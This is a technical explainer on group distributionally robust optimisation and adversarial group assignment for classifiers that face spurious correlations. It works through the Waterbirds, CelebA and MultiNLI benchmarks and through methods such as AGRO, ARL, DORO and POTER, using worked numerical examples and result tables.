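# Adversarial group assignment in group distributionally robust optimisation when spurious correlations are unknown

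## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group training

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a classifier to do well on whichever group of examples it handles worst, instead of on the average example. Researchers use it against spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but not in general. Group DRO requires someone to split the training data into groups beforehand, and a useful split depends on knowing which feature misleads the classifier. Adversarial group assignment tries to avoid needing that knowledge by using a second optimiser to choose a split that exposes the classifier's failures.

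### How ordinary training picks up a spurious feature

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A classifier with parameters θ takes an input x, such as a photograph, and predicts a label y. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) returns a number near zero when the classifier puts high probability on the right label, and a large number when it confidently picks a wrong one. ERM looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

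min over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

Every example counts the same, and it makes no difference to the sum why the classifier got an example right.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds that shows the trouble this causes. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled each one a waterbird (gulls, mallards and the like) or a landbird, and pasted it onto a new scene: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is the attribute here, meaning the feature whose link with the label is spurious. The 4,795 training images divide as follows, in the counts that *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on inferring groups, lists:

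| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (73.0%) | 184 (3.8%) |
| Waterbird | 56 (1.2%) | 1,057 (22.0%) |

A rule that ignores the bird and predicts the label from the background alone gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right and the other 240 wrong. Water in the picture multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 19, since 95% of waterbirds have it and only 5% of landbirds do. Water is probably also easier for a network to detect than the shape of a bill. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use the term simplicity bias for the tendency of networks under ERM to prefer cues that are easy to fit when several cues predict the label.

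Minimising the average loss does little to improve the classifier on rare groups. Waterbirds on land, for example, have a weight of 0.012 in the average. If their loss rises from 1 to 3, the average rises by only 0.023, and a drop of 0.032 in the loss on landbirds on land cancels that out. In the 2019 experiments, an ERM classifier reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds, with the groups weighted as in training, but 60.0% on its worst group.

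### Groups, worst-group accuracy and subpopulation shift

A group is a subset of the examples. In the standard benchmarks, it is one combination of label and attribute, g = (y, a), so two labels and two backgrounds give the four cells of the table. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) calls the two large cells the majority groups and the two small ones the minority groups. Known groups come from human annotation, and researchers score a method on them whether or not the method used them in training. Inferred groups are those an algorithm assigns without annotation of the attribute.

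Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the known group where the classifier does worst. For the background rule, it is 0% regardless of average accuracy. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) treat worst-group accuracy as a notion of fairness and identify it with John Rawls's max-min criterion of judging an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare.

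A model can score poorly on a group for reasons other than a spurious correlation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe an input as a set of core features, which carry the label, plus attributes. They call a correlation spurious when the label makes an attribute much more probable in training than the core features alone would, but adds nothing at test time. They distinguish this from attribute imbalance (some attributes are rare), class imbalance (some labels are rare) and attribute generalisation (some attributes never occur in training). Waterbirds has a spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. Its landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, and land backgrounds outnumber water backgrounds by nearly as much. Part of what a method gains on Waterbirds may therefore come from correcting these imbalances. Idrissi, Arjovsky and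 colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that subsampling or reweighting to balance classes and groups matched the best methods of the time.

Group DRO addresses subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of the sources that make up the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks, defines the term this way, and every source in the test data also occurs in training. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images and 11.1% of the test images, but pictures of ducks in forests are of the same sort in both. Domain generalisation is the harder case where the test sources are new, as when a tumour detector is trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. One WILDS dataset of satellite images involves both kinds of shift, because its test images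 come from later years than its training images (new sources) but from the same regions (new proportions). The group DRO objective offers no guarantee about sources absent from training.

### The benchmarks

Waterbirds is the smallest of the few datasets that recur throughout this literature. Its validation and test sets have balanced backgrounds within each class, because a random split would have left too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy for that group. This balancing was possible only because the images were made for the dataset.

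CelebA consists of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the attribute is gender. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers who wrote contradictions often used negation words, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a cue for contradiction. The three labels, each with and without negation, make six groups. The smallest, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Yang and colleagues class the shift in MultiNLI as attribute imbalance rather than spurious correlation.

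In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. The attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities, including Muslim, Black and LGBTQ, and the benchmark uses the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each pairing of identity and label. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. ColoredMNIST is a toy dataset of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the label. In the version that *ExMap* uses, the task is to distinguish digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, and 99% of the images in each class share a colour, red for one class and green for the other. In other versions, the correlation is weaker or varies between parts of the data.

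### The group DRO objective

Write L(θ, g) for the average loss over the training examples in group g. Group DRO solves

min over θ of max over g of L(θ, g)

Group distributionally robust optimisation is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected loss over a fixed set of distributions that might occur at test time. If the set is very wide, it includes distributions that would never occur in practice, and training focuses on those. Sagawa and colleagues restrict the set to mixtures of the groups, in any proportions. A weighted average of group losses cannot exceed the largest of them, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the largest loss. Minimising the largest group loss therefore protects against every possible change in the proportions.

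An update can improve the group DRO objective while worsening the ERM average. Suppose a hypothetical half-trained classifier has a loss of 0.1 on landbirds on land, 0.8 on landbirds on water, 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.3 on waterbirds on water. With the Waterbirds counts, the ERM average is 0.19 and the group DRO objective is 2.0. If an update halves the loss on waterbirds on land to 1.0 but doubles the loss on landbirds on land to 0.2, the ERM average rises to 0.25 and the group DRO objective falls to 1.0.

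### One training step

Large networks learn from small batches, and a small batch gives only a noisy idea of which group is currently worst. The online algorithm therefore keeps a running weight q(g) for each group, with the weights adding up to one, and adjusts weights and classifier in turn. In the conference version of the same paper, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) write one step as follows:

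1. Pick a group g at random, each with equal chance, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss and multiply q(g) by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they again add up to one.
4. Move θ down the gradient of the loss on that example, with the move multiplied by the new q(g).

In an example with the four losses above, every weight starts at 0.25 and η is 0.5, which is large enough to make the changes visible. If the first draw is a waterbird on land, with loss 2.0, its group's weight becomes 0.25 × exp(1.0) = 0.680. The four weights now sum to 1.430, and after rescaling this group has 0.475 and each of the others 0.175. The classifier then takes its gradient step at 0.475 of full length. If the next draw is a landbird on land, with loss 0.1, the multiplier is only exp(0.05) = 1.05. That group's weight rises to 0.182 after rescaling,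 and the step is less than half as long as the first. A group whose loss stays high keeps gaining weight until the classifier improves on it.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) introduced an older, greedier version to train a language model that would still perform well when the mix of topics changed. It treats topics as groups and caps each group's weight q(g) at p(g)/α, where p(g) is the group's share of the training data and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses the same cap and greedy algorithm for group DRO, as does *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022), one of the two adversarial methods central to this subject. *AGRO* describes an algorithm that keeps a moving average of each group's loss, ranks the groups, multiplies the losses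 in the worst α-fraction of groups by 1/α, and gives every other group a minimum weight of 0.1.

With four groups and α = 0.25, the worst α-fraction is exactly one group, and its multiplier is 4. For a batch with one example from each group and the losses above:

| Group | Loss | Online weight after one step | Greedy weight | Greedy weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
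| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 0.475 | 4 | 8.00 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

A single group now contributes nearly 99% of the objective that the classifier minimises. If one instead applies the cap to raw shares of the data, the 56 waterbirds on land can never receive more than 5.8% of the total weight at α = 0.2, however badly the classifier does on them. Paranjape and colleagues remark that α = 0.2 typically picks out one worst group in a two-class problem, which suggests that they count groups rather than examples.

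Researchers report different experiences with the greedy version. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and give this as a reason for adjusting the weights gradually, while Paranjape and colleagues call it efficient and stable. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that, with gradual updates and convex losses, the gap to the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. A neural network's loss is not convex, however.

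A simpler method fixes each group's weight at the inverse of its size throughout training. In 2019 experiments, this worked fairly well on the image datasets, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds against 91.4% for group DRO, and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA. It failed on MultiNLI, where fixed weights gave 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%. A small group can be easier to learn than a large one, so size alone is not a reliable guide to difficulty. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights reproduces the group DRO solution, but Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-point example with a non-convex loss where no fixed weights do.

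### Why large networks need strong regularisation

So far the classifier has made training errors, which the group weights can act on, but a large network may fit every training example almost perfectly. All the group losses are then close to zero, and so is their maximum, so any such network is as good a solution for group DRO as for ERM. Its failures appear only on test data, which the training objective does not include.

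Sagawa and colleagues tested this with ResNet50, an image network, and BERT, a language model. They then made perfect fitting impossible, either with a strong ℓ2 penalty (a charge on large parameters, up to 10,000 times the usual size) or with early stopping after one pass through the images or three through the text. Their worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, are history by now, but they set the pattern for later work:

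| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 |

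Under standard regularisation, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. Waterbirds was a partial exception, with a 17-point gain that the paper's discussion does not mention. Stronger regularisation alone made ERM worse on the image datasets. When a network cannot fit all the training data, ERM sacrifices accuracy on the small groups. Under the strong penalty, its training accuracy on its worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7%. Group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst group in training and kept most of that accuracy on the test set. Its average accuracy was less than three points below that of ERM with the same regularisation. The stronger penalty did not help BERT, so the gain on MultiNLI depends on early stopping alone.

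Performance still dropped more from training to test for small groups than for large ones. The remedy was to add C/√n(g) to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n(g) is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. At C = 2, the best setting on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

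A large network may rely on the background even when it has room to learn the bird as well. To study why, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied the size of the model while weighting the groups equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while the widest ones, which had no training error, exceeded 60%. They attribute this to a tendency of such networks to favour solutions that require less memorising. On Waterbirds, a network that uses the background has only 240 exceptions to memorise. If the bird itself is a noisier cue, using it could leave more exceptions than that. Their simulations supported this explanation. Larger models had higher worst-group error only when the majority groups were large and the spurious feature was the more informative one, and the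 effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise. Discarding most of the majority examples also helped, enough that a large model trained on under 5% of the data matched a small model trained on all of it.

These networks are old, and better pretraining has raised the worst-group accuracy that ERM reaches on its own. Paranjape and colleagues reported in 2022 that ERM alone reached 65.9% on the worst MultiNLI group with a BERT model and 84.8% with the newer DeBERTa, which they also trained for longer and in larger batches.

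### Where the group labels come from

Group DRO trains on triplets (x, y, g), but ordinary datasets lack the group label g. Group labels were easy to obtain for the benchmarks, but they can take much more work elsewhere. The backgrounds in Waterbirds were known because the images are composites, CelebA came with gender annotations, and a word search finds the negations in MultiNLI. The trained classifier does not need g at test time, but every training example must have it, including in recent work such as the 2026 algorithm of Cairney-Leeming and colleagues. Delzer and Bender, who use group DRO as one of their standard baselines, conclude that the need for group labels hinders many correction methods in practice because manual annotation is often infeasible.

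Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. In a side experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ERM. But the researchers could pick lipstick as a sensible proxy only because they already knew that gender was the problem. Annotators can label only attributes that someone has thought of, and a classifier may rely on a feature that no one has considered. AGRO, which trains a grouping model adversarially against the classifier, and EIIL, which chooses groups to break an invariance, both aim to infer the missing group label g without anyone naming the attribute.

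## What an unrestricted adversary does when it assigns the groups

Adversarial group assignment adds a second maximisation to group DRO. Ordinary group DRO looks for the worst group in a fixed list, whereas here an optimiser, the adversary, also looks for the list that makes the worst group as bad as possible. Write P(i, g) for the probability that example i belongs to group g, so that each example's probabilities over the m groups add up to one. This is a soft assignment, and a hard assignment is the special case where every probability is 0 or 1. The loss of a group becomes a weighted average,

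L(θ, g; P) = Σ P(i, g) ℓ(i) / Σ P(i, g)

where ℓ(i) is the classifier's loss on example i and both sums run over the examples. The whole problem is

min over θ of max over P in A of max over g of L(θ, g; P)

Here A is the set of assignments the adversary can choose from. In AGRO, a neural network called the grouper produces the assignment P, so A contains every assignment that network can represent. Assignments can also be learned cooperatively rather than adversarially. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) trains a group classifier to find groups that are each well served by their own classifier.

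### Eight examples and two groups

Suppose a half-trained classifier has the losses below on eight pictures, two for each combination of recorded label and background. Picture A shows a waterbird on a water background but is recorded as a landbird.

| Picture | Recorded label | Background | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Landbird (wrong) | Water | 3.0 |
| B | Waterbird | Land | 2.0 |
| C | Landbird | Water | 1.0 |
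| D | Waterbird | Land | 0.8 |
| E | Waterbird | Water | 0.5 |
| F | Landbird | Land | 0.4 |
| G | Waterbird | Water | 0.2 |
| H | Landbird | Land | 0.1 |

The average loss is 1.0. Among the known groups, landbirds on water (A and C) do worst, with a loss of 2.0.

If an adversary can split the pictures into two groups however it likes, its best move is to put A in a group by itself, because a group's average loss cannot exceed the largest loss in it. This gives a worst-group loss of 3.0. Training then concentrates on A, which has the highest loss and, in this case, the wrong label.

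If each group must hold at least a quarter of the pictures, the adversary groups A with B, which gives a worst-group loss of 2.5. If each must hold half, it groups A, B, C and D together, which gives 1.7. In both cases it puts the pictures with the highest losses in one group. A and B have different labels and backgrounds, and share only the classifier's poor performance on them.

Putting all eight pictures in one group gives a worst-group loss of 1.0, the ERM average. No split gives a lower one, because at least one group in any split has a loss at or above the average. An adversary that maximised the formula above would therefore avoid this assignment, but Paranjape and colleagues found that AGRO's grouper can collapse into it from a random start. Their pseudocode sums a group's loss over the batch instead of averaging it, and the sum is largest (8.0 here) when one group holds every picture.

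When groups have a minimum size, the worst-group loss is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) defines the α-CVaR as the largest value of Σ w(i) ℓ(i) over all non-negative weights that add up to one and are each at most 1/(αn). When αn is a whole number, this is the average of the αn highest losses.

The adversary reaches exactly this value. Dividing each P(i, g) by the group's total membership gives weights that sum to one. No P(i, g) exceeds 1 and the total is at least αn, so no weight exceeds 1/(αn). Conversely, the assignment P(i, g) = αn × w(i) reproduces any permitted weights. Soft assignment therefore gives the adversary no advantage over hard assignment, except that it can include a fraction of an example when αn is not a whole number. Extra groups don't help either, provided there are enough examples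 for every group to reach the minimum size. The greedy version of group DRO caps group weights in the same way, with q(g) ≤ p(g)/α, and the two coincide when every example is its own group.

There is a good argument for such an adversary. *DORO*, a companion paper by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), proves that if every known group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, the α-CVaR is at least as large as the loss of the worst known group. (In the example, the CVaR is 2.5 and the worst group's loss is 2.0.) Lowering the CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of every group at least that large, including groups no one has thought of. However, the bound can be far above the actual losses, and it becomes uninformative when the loss only counts mistakes.

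### When the loss counts mistakes

Accuracy corresponds to the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction e of the n examples wrong, and the adversary must build a group of at least αn. If e is at least α, there are enough mistakes to fill the group, and its loss is 1. If e is smaller, the adversary puts in all e × n mistakes and has to make up the numbers with correct predictions, so the loss is e × n divided by αn. Together,

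α-CVaR of the zero-one loss = min(1, e/α)

The formula depends on the classifier only through its average error. It ranks classifiers exactly as average error does, except that all classifiers for which it reaches 1 are tied.

On Waterbirds, the background rule makes 240 training mistakes, all in the two minority groups, where it is always wrong. A hypothetical classifier that makes 300 mistakes, spread evenly, has about 94% accuracy in every group. At α = 0.1, the background rule has a CVaR of 0.50 and the hypothetical classifier 0.63, so the background rule scores better under the unrestricted worst case. A smaller α does not help. Putting all the weight on the 56 waterbirds on land requires an α of 1.2% or less, and at 1.2% every classifier with 56 mistakes or more has a CVaR of 1, so the two classifiers tie.

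Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a more general result. Their adversary gives each example a weight r(x, y). The weights must average one, and their f-divergence from one can be at most δ. The f-divergence is the average of f(r) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0, and choosing f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The adversarial risk is the loss under the worst permitted weights. In their first theorem, they show that under the zero-one loss, a classifier with an adversarial risk below 1 has a lower adversarial risk than another classifier exactly when its ordinary error is lower. If a classifier's adversarial risk equals 1, every classifier with the same or a higher error also has an adversarial risk of 1.

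The proof uses the fact that the classifier gets each example either right or wrong. Averaging the adversary's weights separately over the correct examples and the incorrect ones leaves the weighted loss unchanged and, because f is convex, keeps the weights within budget. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, one for each kind of example, and the best pair depends only on the error rate. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to CVaR, a limiting case of these divergences.

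Hu and colleagues have two further theorems for smooth losses such as cross-entropy, which classifiers train on. The first assumes that the classifier can be any function, the true distribution is known, f is differentiable, and the loss belongs to a family that includes the common ones. Under these assumptions, some solution of the adversarial problem makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. The second theorem covers finite data and ordinary models, including deep networks, that output a single number. At any point where adversarial training settles, ERM would also settle with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. So the unrestricted adversary can change what a network learns, but largely by making it more sensitive to outliers.

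These theorems do not rule out a gain on the known groups. The first compares classifiers by the adversary's own measure, whereas researchers score them on groups defined by an attribute. Training on a smooth CVaR loss could happen to improve those scores, but nothing in the objective directs training towards such groups.

The result also applies only to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues avoid it by choosing at random among several classifiers. They take five classifiers that are each 90% accurate, with at least four correct on every example. Each classifier alone has a 10%-CVaR of 1, while the random mixture has 0.2 at the same average accuracy. Mixing helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes, and five networks that all rely on the background would fail on the same birds.

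Hu and colleagues compared ERM, their unrestricted adversary and a restricted one that could reweight only whole classes. They trained linear models on eight datasets and measured the worst error under a limited change in class proportions. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, this error was 30.4% for ERM, 30.4% for the unrestricted adversary and 19.1% for the restricted one. The restricted adversary had a higher average error than ERM, at 18.7% against 15.3%. It had the lowest worst-case error on seven datasets and roughly tied with ERM on the eighth, which is expected because it trains for the same shift used in the test. The unrestricted adversary did better than ERM on only two datasets.

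### Restrictions do the useful work

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the adversary having "too much (non-parametric) freedom", meaning that the weight on one example places almost no constraint on the weight of another. They propose that the user supply groups based on knowledge of how the data might shift, and they say explicitly that the groups should not be inferred from the data. When the spurious correlations are unknown, the user lacks that knowledge, so a method has to link the examples' weights in some other way, which means restricting A.

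One way is to limit the adversary's inputs. In the eight-picture example, an adversary given only the recorded label and the background cannot separate A from C, since both are landbirds on water. The highest-loss group it can form is the two together, which is the worst known group, with a loss of 2.0. If it is given only the background, its highest-loss group is the four pictures with water, whose loss of 1.18 almost hides the failure. So the inputs need to contain the spurious feature but not enough detail to pick out individual pictures.

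Real groupers have much richer inputs. AGRO's grouper receives the label and the probabilities predicted by a reference model, a first classifier trained by ERM. The reference model's loss can be computed from these, so the inputs alone do not stop the grouper from sorting by loss. Its limited capacity also matters, because a small network gives similar memberships to similar inputs. EIIL, introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021), instead optimises a separate membership probability for every training example. This places no limit on capacity, and EIIL relies on a different objective from the worst-group loss. A minimum group size is the weakest restriction, because with no other restriction the problem reduces to CVaR again.

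### A weight for each example

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) restricts the adversary by limiting its capacity. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues developed it in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) for cases where law or privacy keeps features such as race and sex out of the data. They call a subgroup computationally identifiable if some function in a given family returns 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Few subgroups qualify when the family contains only simple functions, but if it contains all possible functions, every subset qualifies and the adversary is unrestricted again.

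ARL trains two models in alternation. The adversary is a function f(x, y) that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each example, and its output sets the example's weight:

λ(i) = 1 + n × f(i) / Σ f(j)

The classifier minimises the weighted loss Σ λ(i) ℓ(i), and the adversary maximises it. If f is 0.9 for the two recorded landbirds on water in the example and 0.1 for the other six pictures, the outputs add up to 2.4. The two landbirds then get a weight of 1 + 8 × 0.9/2.4 = 4.0 and the others 1.33. The added 1 keeps every weight at or above 1, and dividing by the sum stops the adversary from raising the loss without limit by scaling up all its outputs. The adversary could still single out one picture and give it a weight close to 9, but the simplicity of f prevents this. On the small datasets in the paper, a linear adversary worked best, and Lahoti and colleagues warn that a more expressive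 one risks overfitting to outliers.

They tested ARL on Adult, LSAC (law school admissions) and COMPAS (whether defendants reoffend), and compared it with ERM and a 2018 method by Hashimoto and colleagues that upweights the examples with the largest losses. The score is the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The figures below are for the protected group with the lowest AUC, averaged over ten runs.

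| Dataset | ERM | Loss-based DRO, original tuning | Loss-based DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL beat the loss-based method on all three datasets, but it beat ERM by only about one point on Adult and LSAC and was 1.6 points worse than ERM on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues link this difference to how well the other features predict group membership. A linear model could predict race from the remaining features and the label with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. However, high accuracy is easy to reach when most people in a dataset belong to one race. The explanation also fits sex less well, since the model predicted sex with 78% accuracy on COMPAS and 58% on LSAC.

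Some of the gain may also come from balancing the classes. Only 23% of the Adult examples are in the positive class, and ARL gave high weights even to positive examples that the classifier already got right.

Creager and colleagues describe group DRO as sharing importance weights across training examples, with the groups determining which examples share a weight. Any assignment, together with a weight for each group, gives every example a weight, but the assignment cannot be recovered from those weights. If waterbirds on land and landbirds on water both have a weight of 4, the weights do not show that these are two separate failures. Group DRO would treat them as two groups and shift weight to one when the other improved. Groups can also be inspected. Paranjape and colleagues' main criticism of ARL is that weights on individual examples rule out any later analysis of error patterns. With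 only two groups, the difference nearly vanishes. If all the weight falls on the worse group, each example's share is proportional to its membership in that group, so the grouper is a weighting function much like ARL's.

Parametric adversaries also describe the worst case with a trained model, but without forming groups. The best-known example, *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), uses a generative model that assigns a probability density to every pair of input and label, and requires the model to stay close to the real data distribution. The same method appears in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis that also uses the trained adversaries to judge which of two classifiers is more robust. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) models the ratio between the adversary's distribution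 and the data directly, so the adversary's output is again a weight for each example. It reports that parametric adversaries handle noisy training data better than nonparametric ones, though they require training a second network.

### Mislabelled examples

Mislabelled data is the main practical objection to any adversary that looks for high losses. A mislabelled example has a high loss when the classifier predicts its true class. As the classifier improves on the rare groups, mislabelled examples can make up a growing share of those it still appears to get wrong.

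Paranjape and colleagues normally used 12 groups for CelebA. When they raised the number to 500, AGRO produced very small groups, one of which contained pictures of a celebrity with ginger hair. The dataset labels this person blonde, so the classifier's correct predictions of "not blonde" counted as errors and gave the group a high error rate. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy also fell when they used many groups, or when they set α so low that training upweighted only one group. They suspect that such groups contain noisy examples or outliers. With very few groups or a high α, the results moved towards those of ERM, so both the number of groups and α have to be set between these extremes.

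Zhai and colleagues studied the problem in *DORO* using 5,049 training examples from COMPAS. Under both CVaR and a related f-divergence objective, test accuracy was below that of ERM and fluctuated sharply during training, even though the training loss fell steadily. They then trained an ERM model and deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and did this five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both robust objectives were stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set, ERM became only slightly worse, but both robust objectives became much worse and unstable again. The label flips are stronger evidence than the deletions that outliers cause these failures, because deleting the hardest fifth of the data may also remove members of a rare group, and it makes the task easier in any case.

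Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), builds the deletion into training. At each step it drops the fraction ε of the batch with the highest losses and applies the robust objective to the rest. With ε = 1/8 in the eight-picture example, DORO drops A, the mislabelled bird. At α = 1/4, the worst quarter of the other seven is B and three quarters of C, with an average loss of 1.57, so training focuses on correctly labelled birds against unusual backgrounds.

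However, DORO uses only the size of the loss to distinguish wrong labels from rare examples. Its theory requires ε to be at least the true noise level, which the user has to guess. If the classifier relies on the background in Waterbirds, the 240 training images with the highest loss are the minority groups, which make up 5.0% of the data. Applying ε = 0.05 to the whole training set would then discard 239 of them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO has no convergence guarantee and that its filtering can fail even when estimating a mean from contaminated data.

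ARL offers partial protection against label noise because randomly flipped labels follow no simple pattern that a linear adversary could find. Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels in Adult and compared ARL with the loss-based method at α = 0.2. The two performed about equally well with up to 20% of labels wrong, but the loss-based method's performance dropped sharply beyond that. This threshold is expected, because at 20% there are enough wrong labels to fill the entire worst fifth. ARL's performance also fell with noise, because neither method can distinguish a mistake on a true label from a mistake on a false one.

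*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes POTER, a more recent method that does not use the loss. POTER uses a small validation set with clean labels and known groups to build a reference set made up mainly of minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. Optimal transport then matches the training data to the reference set so as to minimise the total squared distance between matched examples, measured in the features of a pretrained network. Only examples with the same recorded label can be matched, so that birds of different classes are not paired because they share a background.

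The solution gives each training example a dual potential, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example counted for more. Examples that resemble the reference set have low potentials. POTER sets each weight in proportion to exp(−potential/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are, and then runs ordinary training once. On Waterbirds, the two minority groups received on average 6.3 and 10.2 times the uniform weight. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird gets a low weight even if its loss is large, because its features are still far from those of real waterbirds on land.

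Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy. AFR upweights high-loss examples and retrains a network's last layer. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours.

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 30% noise | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 54.8 |
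| AFR | 88.3 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 58.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 78.2 |

Group DRO lost more than 34 points on each dataset even though it had the true group labels, so better inferred groups alone would not solve the noise problem. KNN-RAD did even worse when the noise was confined to the minority groups. With 60% of the labels in those groups wrong, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.5%, compared with 78.3% for POTER. The comparison did not include an adversarial grouper, but any method that passes its inferred groups to group DRO probably shares the weakness. POTER's robustness comes from a validation set already annotated with the spurious attribute, whereas adversarial assignment is supposed to work when that attribute is unknown.

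## AGRO: a trained grouping model that plays against the classifier

AGRO, which Paranjape and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2023, trains two networks in a zero-sum game. The classifier, with parameters θ, predicts labels. The grouper, with parameters φ, takes a description of example i and outputs the probabilities P(i, g) that the example belongs to each of m groups. Both networks train on the worst-group loss, which the classifier lowers and the grouper raises.

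### The objective

Write p(g; φ) for the share of the data in group g, which is the average of P(i, g) over the n training examples. Write L(θ, g; φ) for the group's average loss, weighted by membership. AGRO's objective is

min over θ of max over φ of max over q in Q(φ) of Σ q(g) L(θ, g; φ)

Q(φ) contains all group weights that add up to one and satisfy q(g) ≤ p(g; φ)/α. This is the cap from the greedy version of group DRO, except that the group shares p(g; φ) now depend on the grouper.

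The cap stops the grouper from gaining much by isolating a single example, because a group with a tiny share can have only a tiny weight. Example i has a total weight of Σ q(g) P(i, g) / (n × p(g; φ)) in the objective, summed over the groups. The cap keeps every q(g)/p(g; φ) at or below 1/α, and the example's memberships add up to one, so its weight is at most 1/(αn). At α = 0.2, no example can count for more than five times its ordinary weight of 1/n. The α-CVaR has the same limit on weights, so AGRO's objective cannot exceed the α-CVaR. Only the grouper's inputs and small size keep the objective from reaching that bound.

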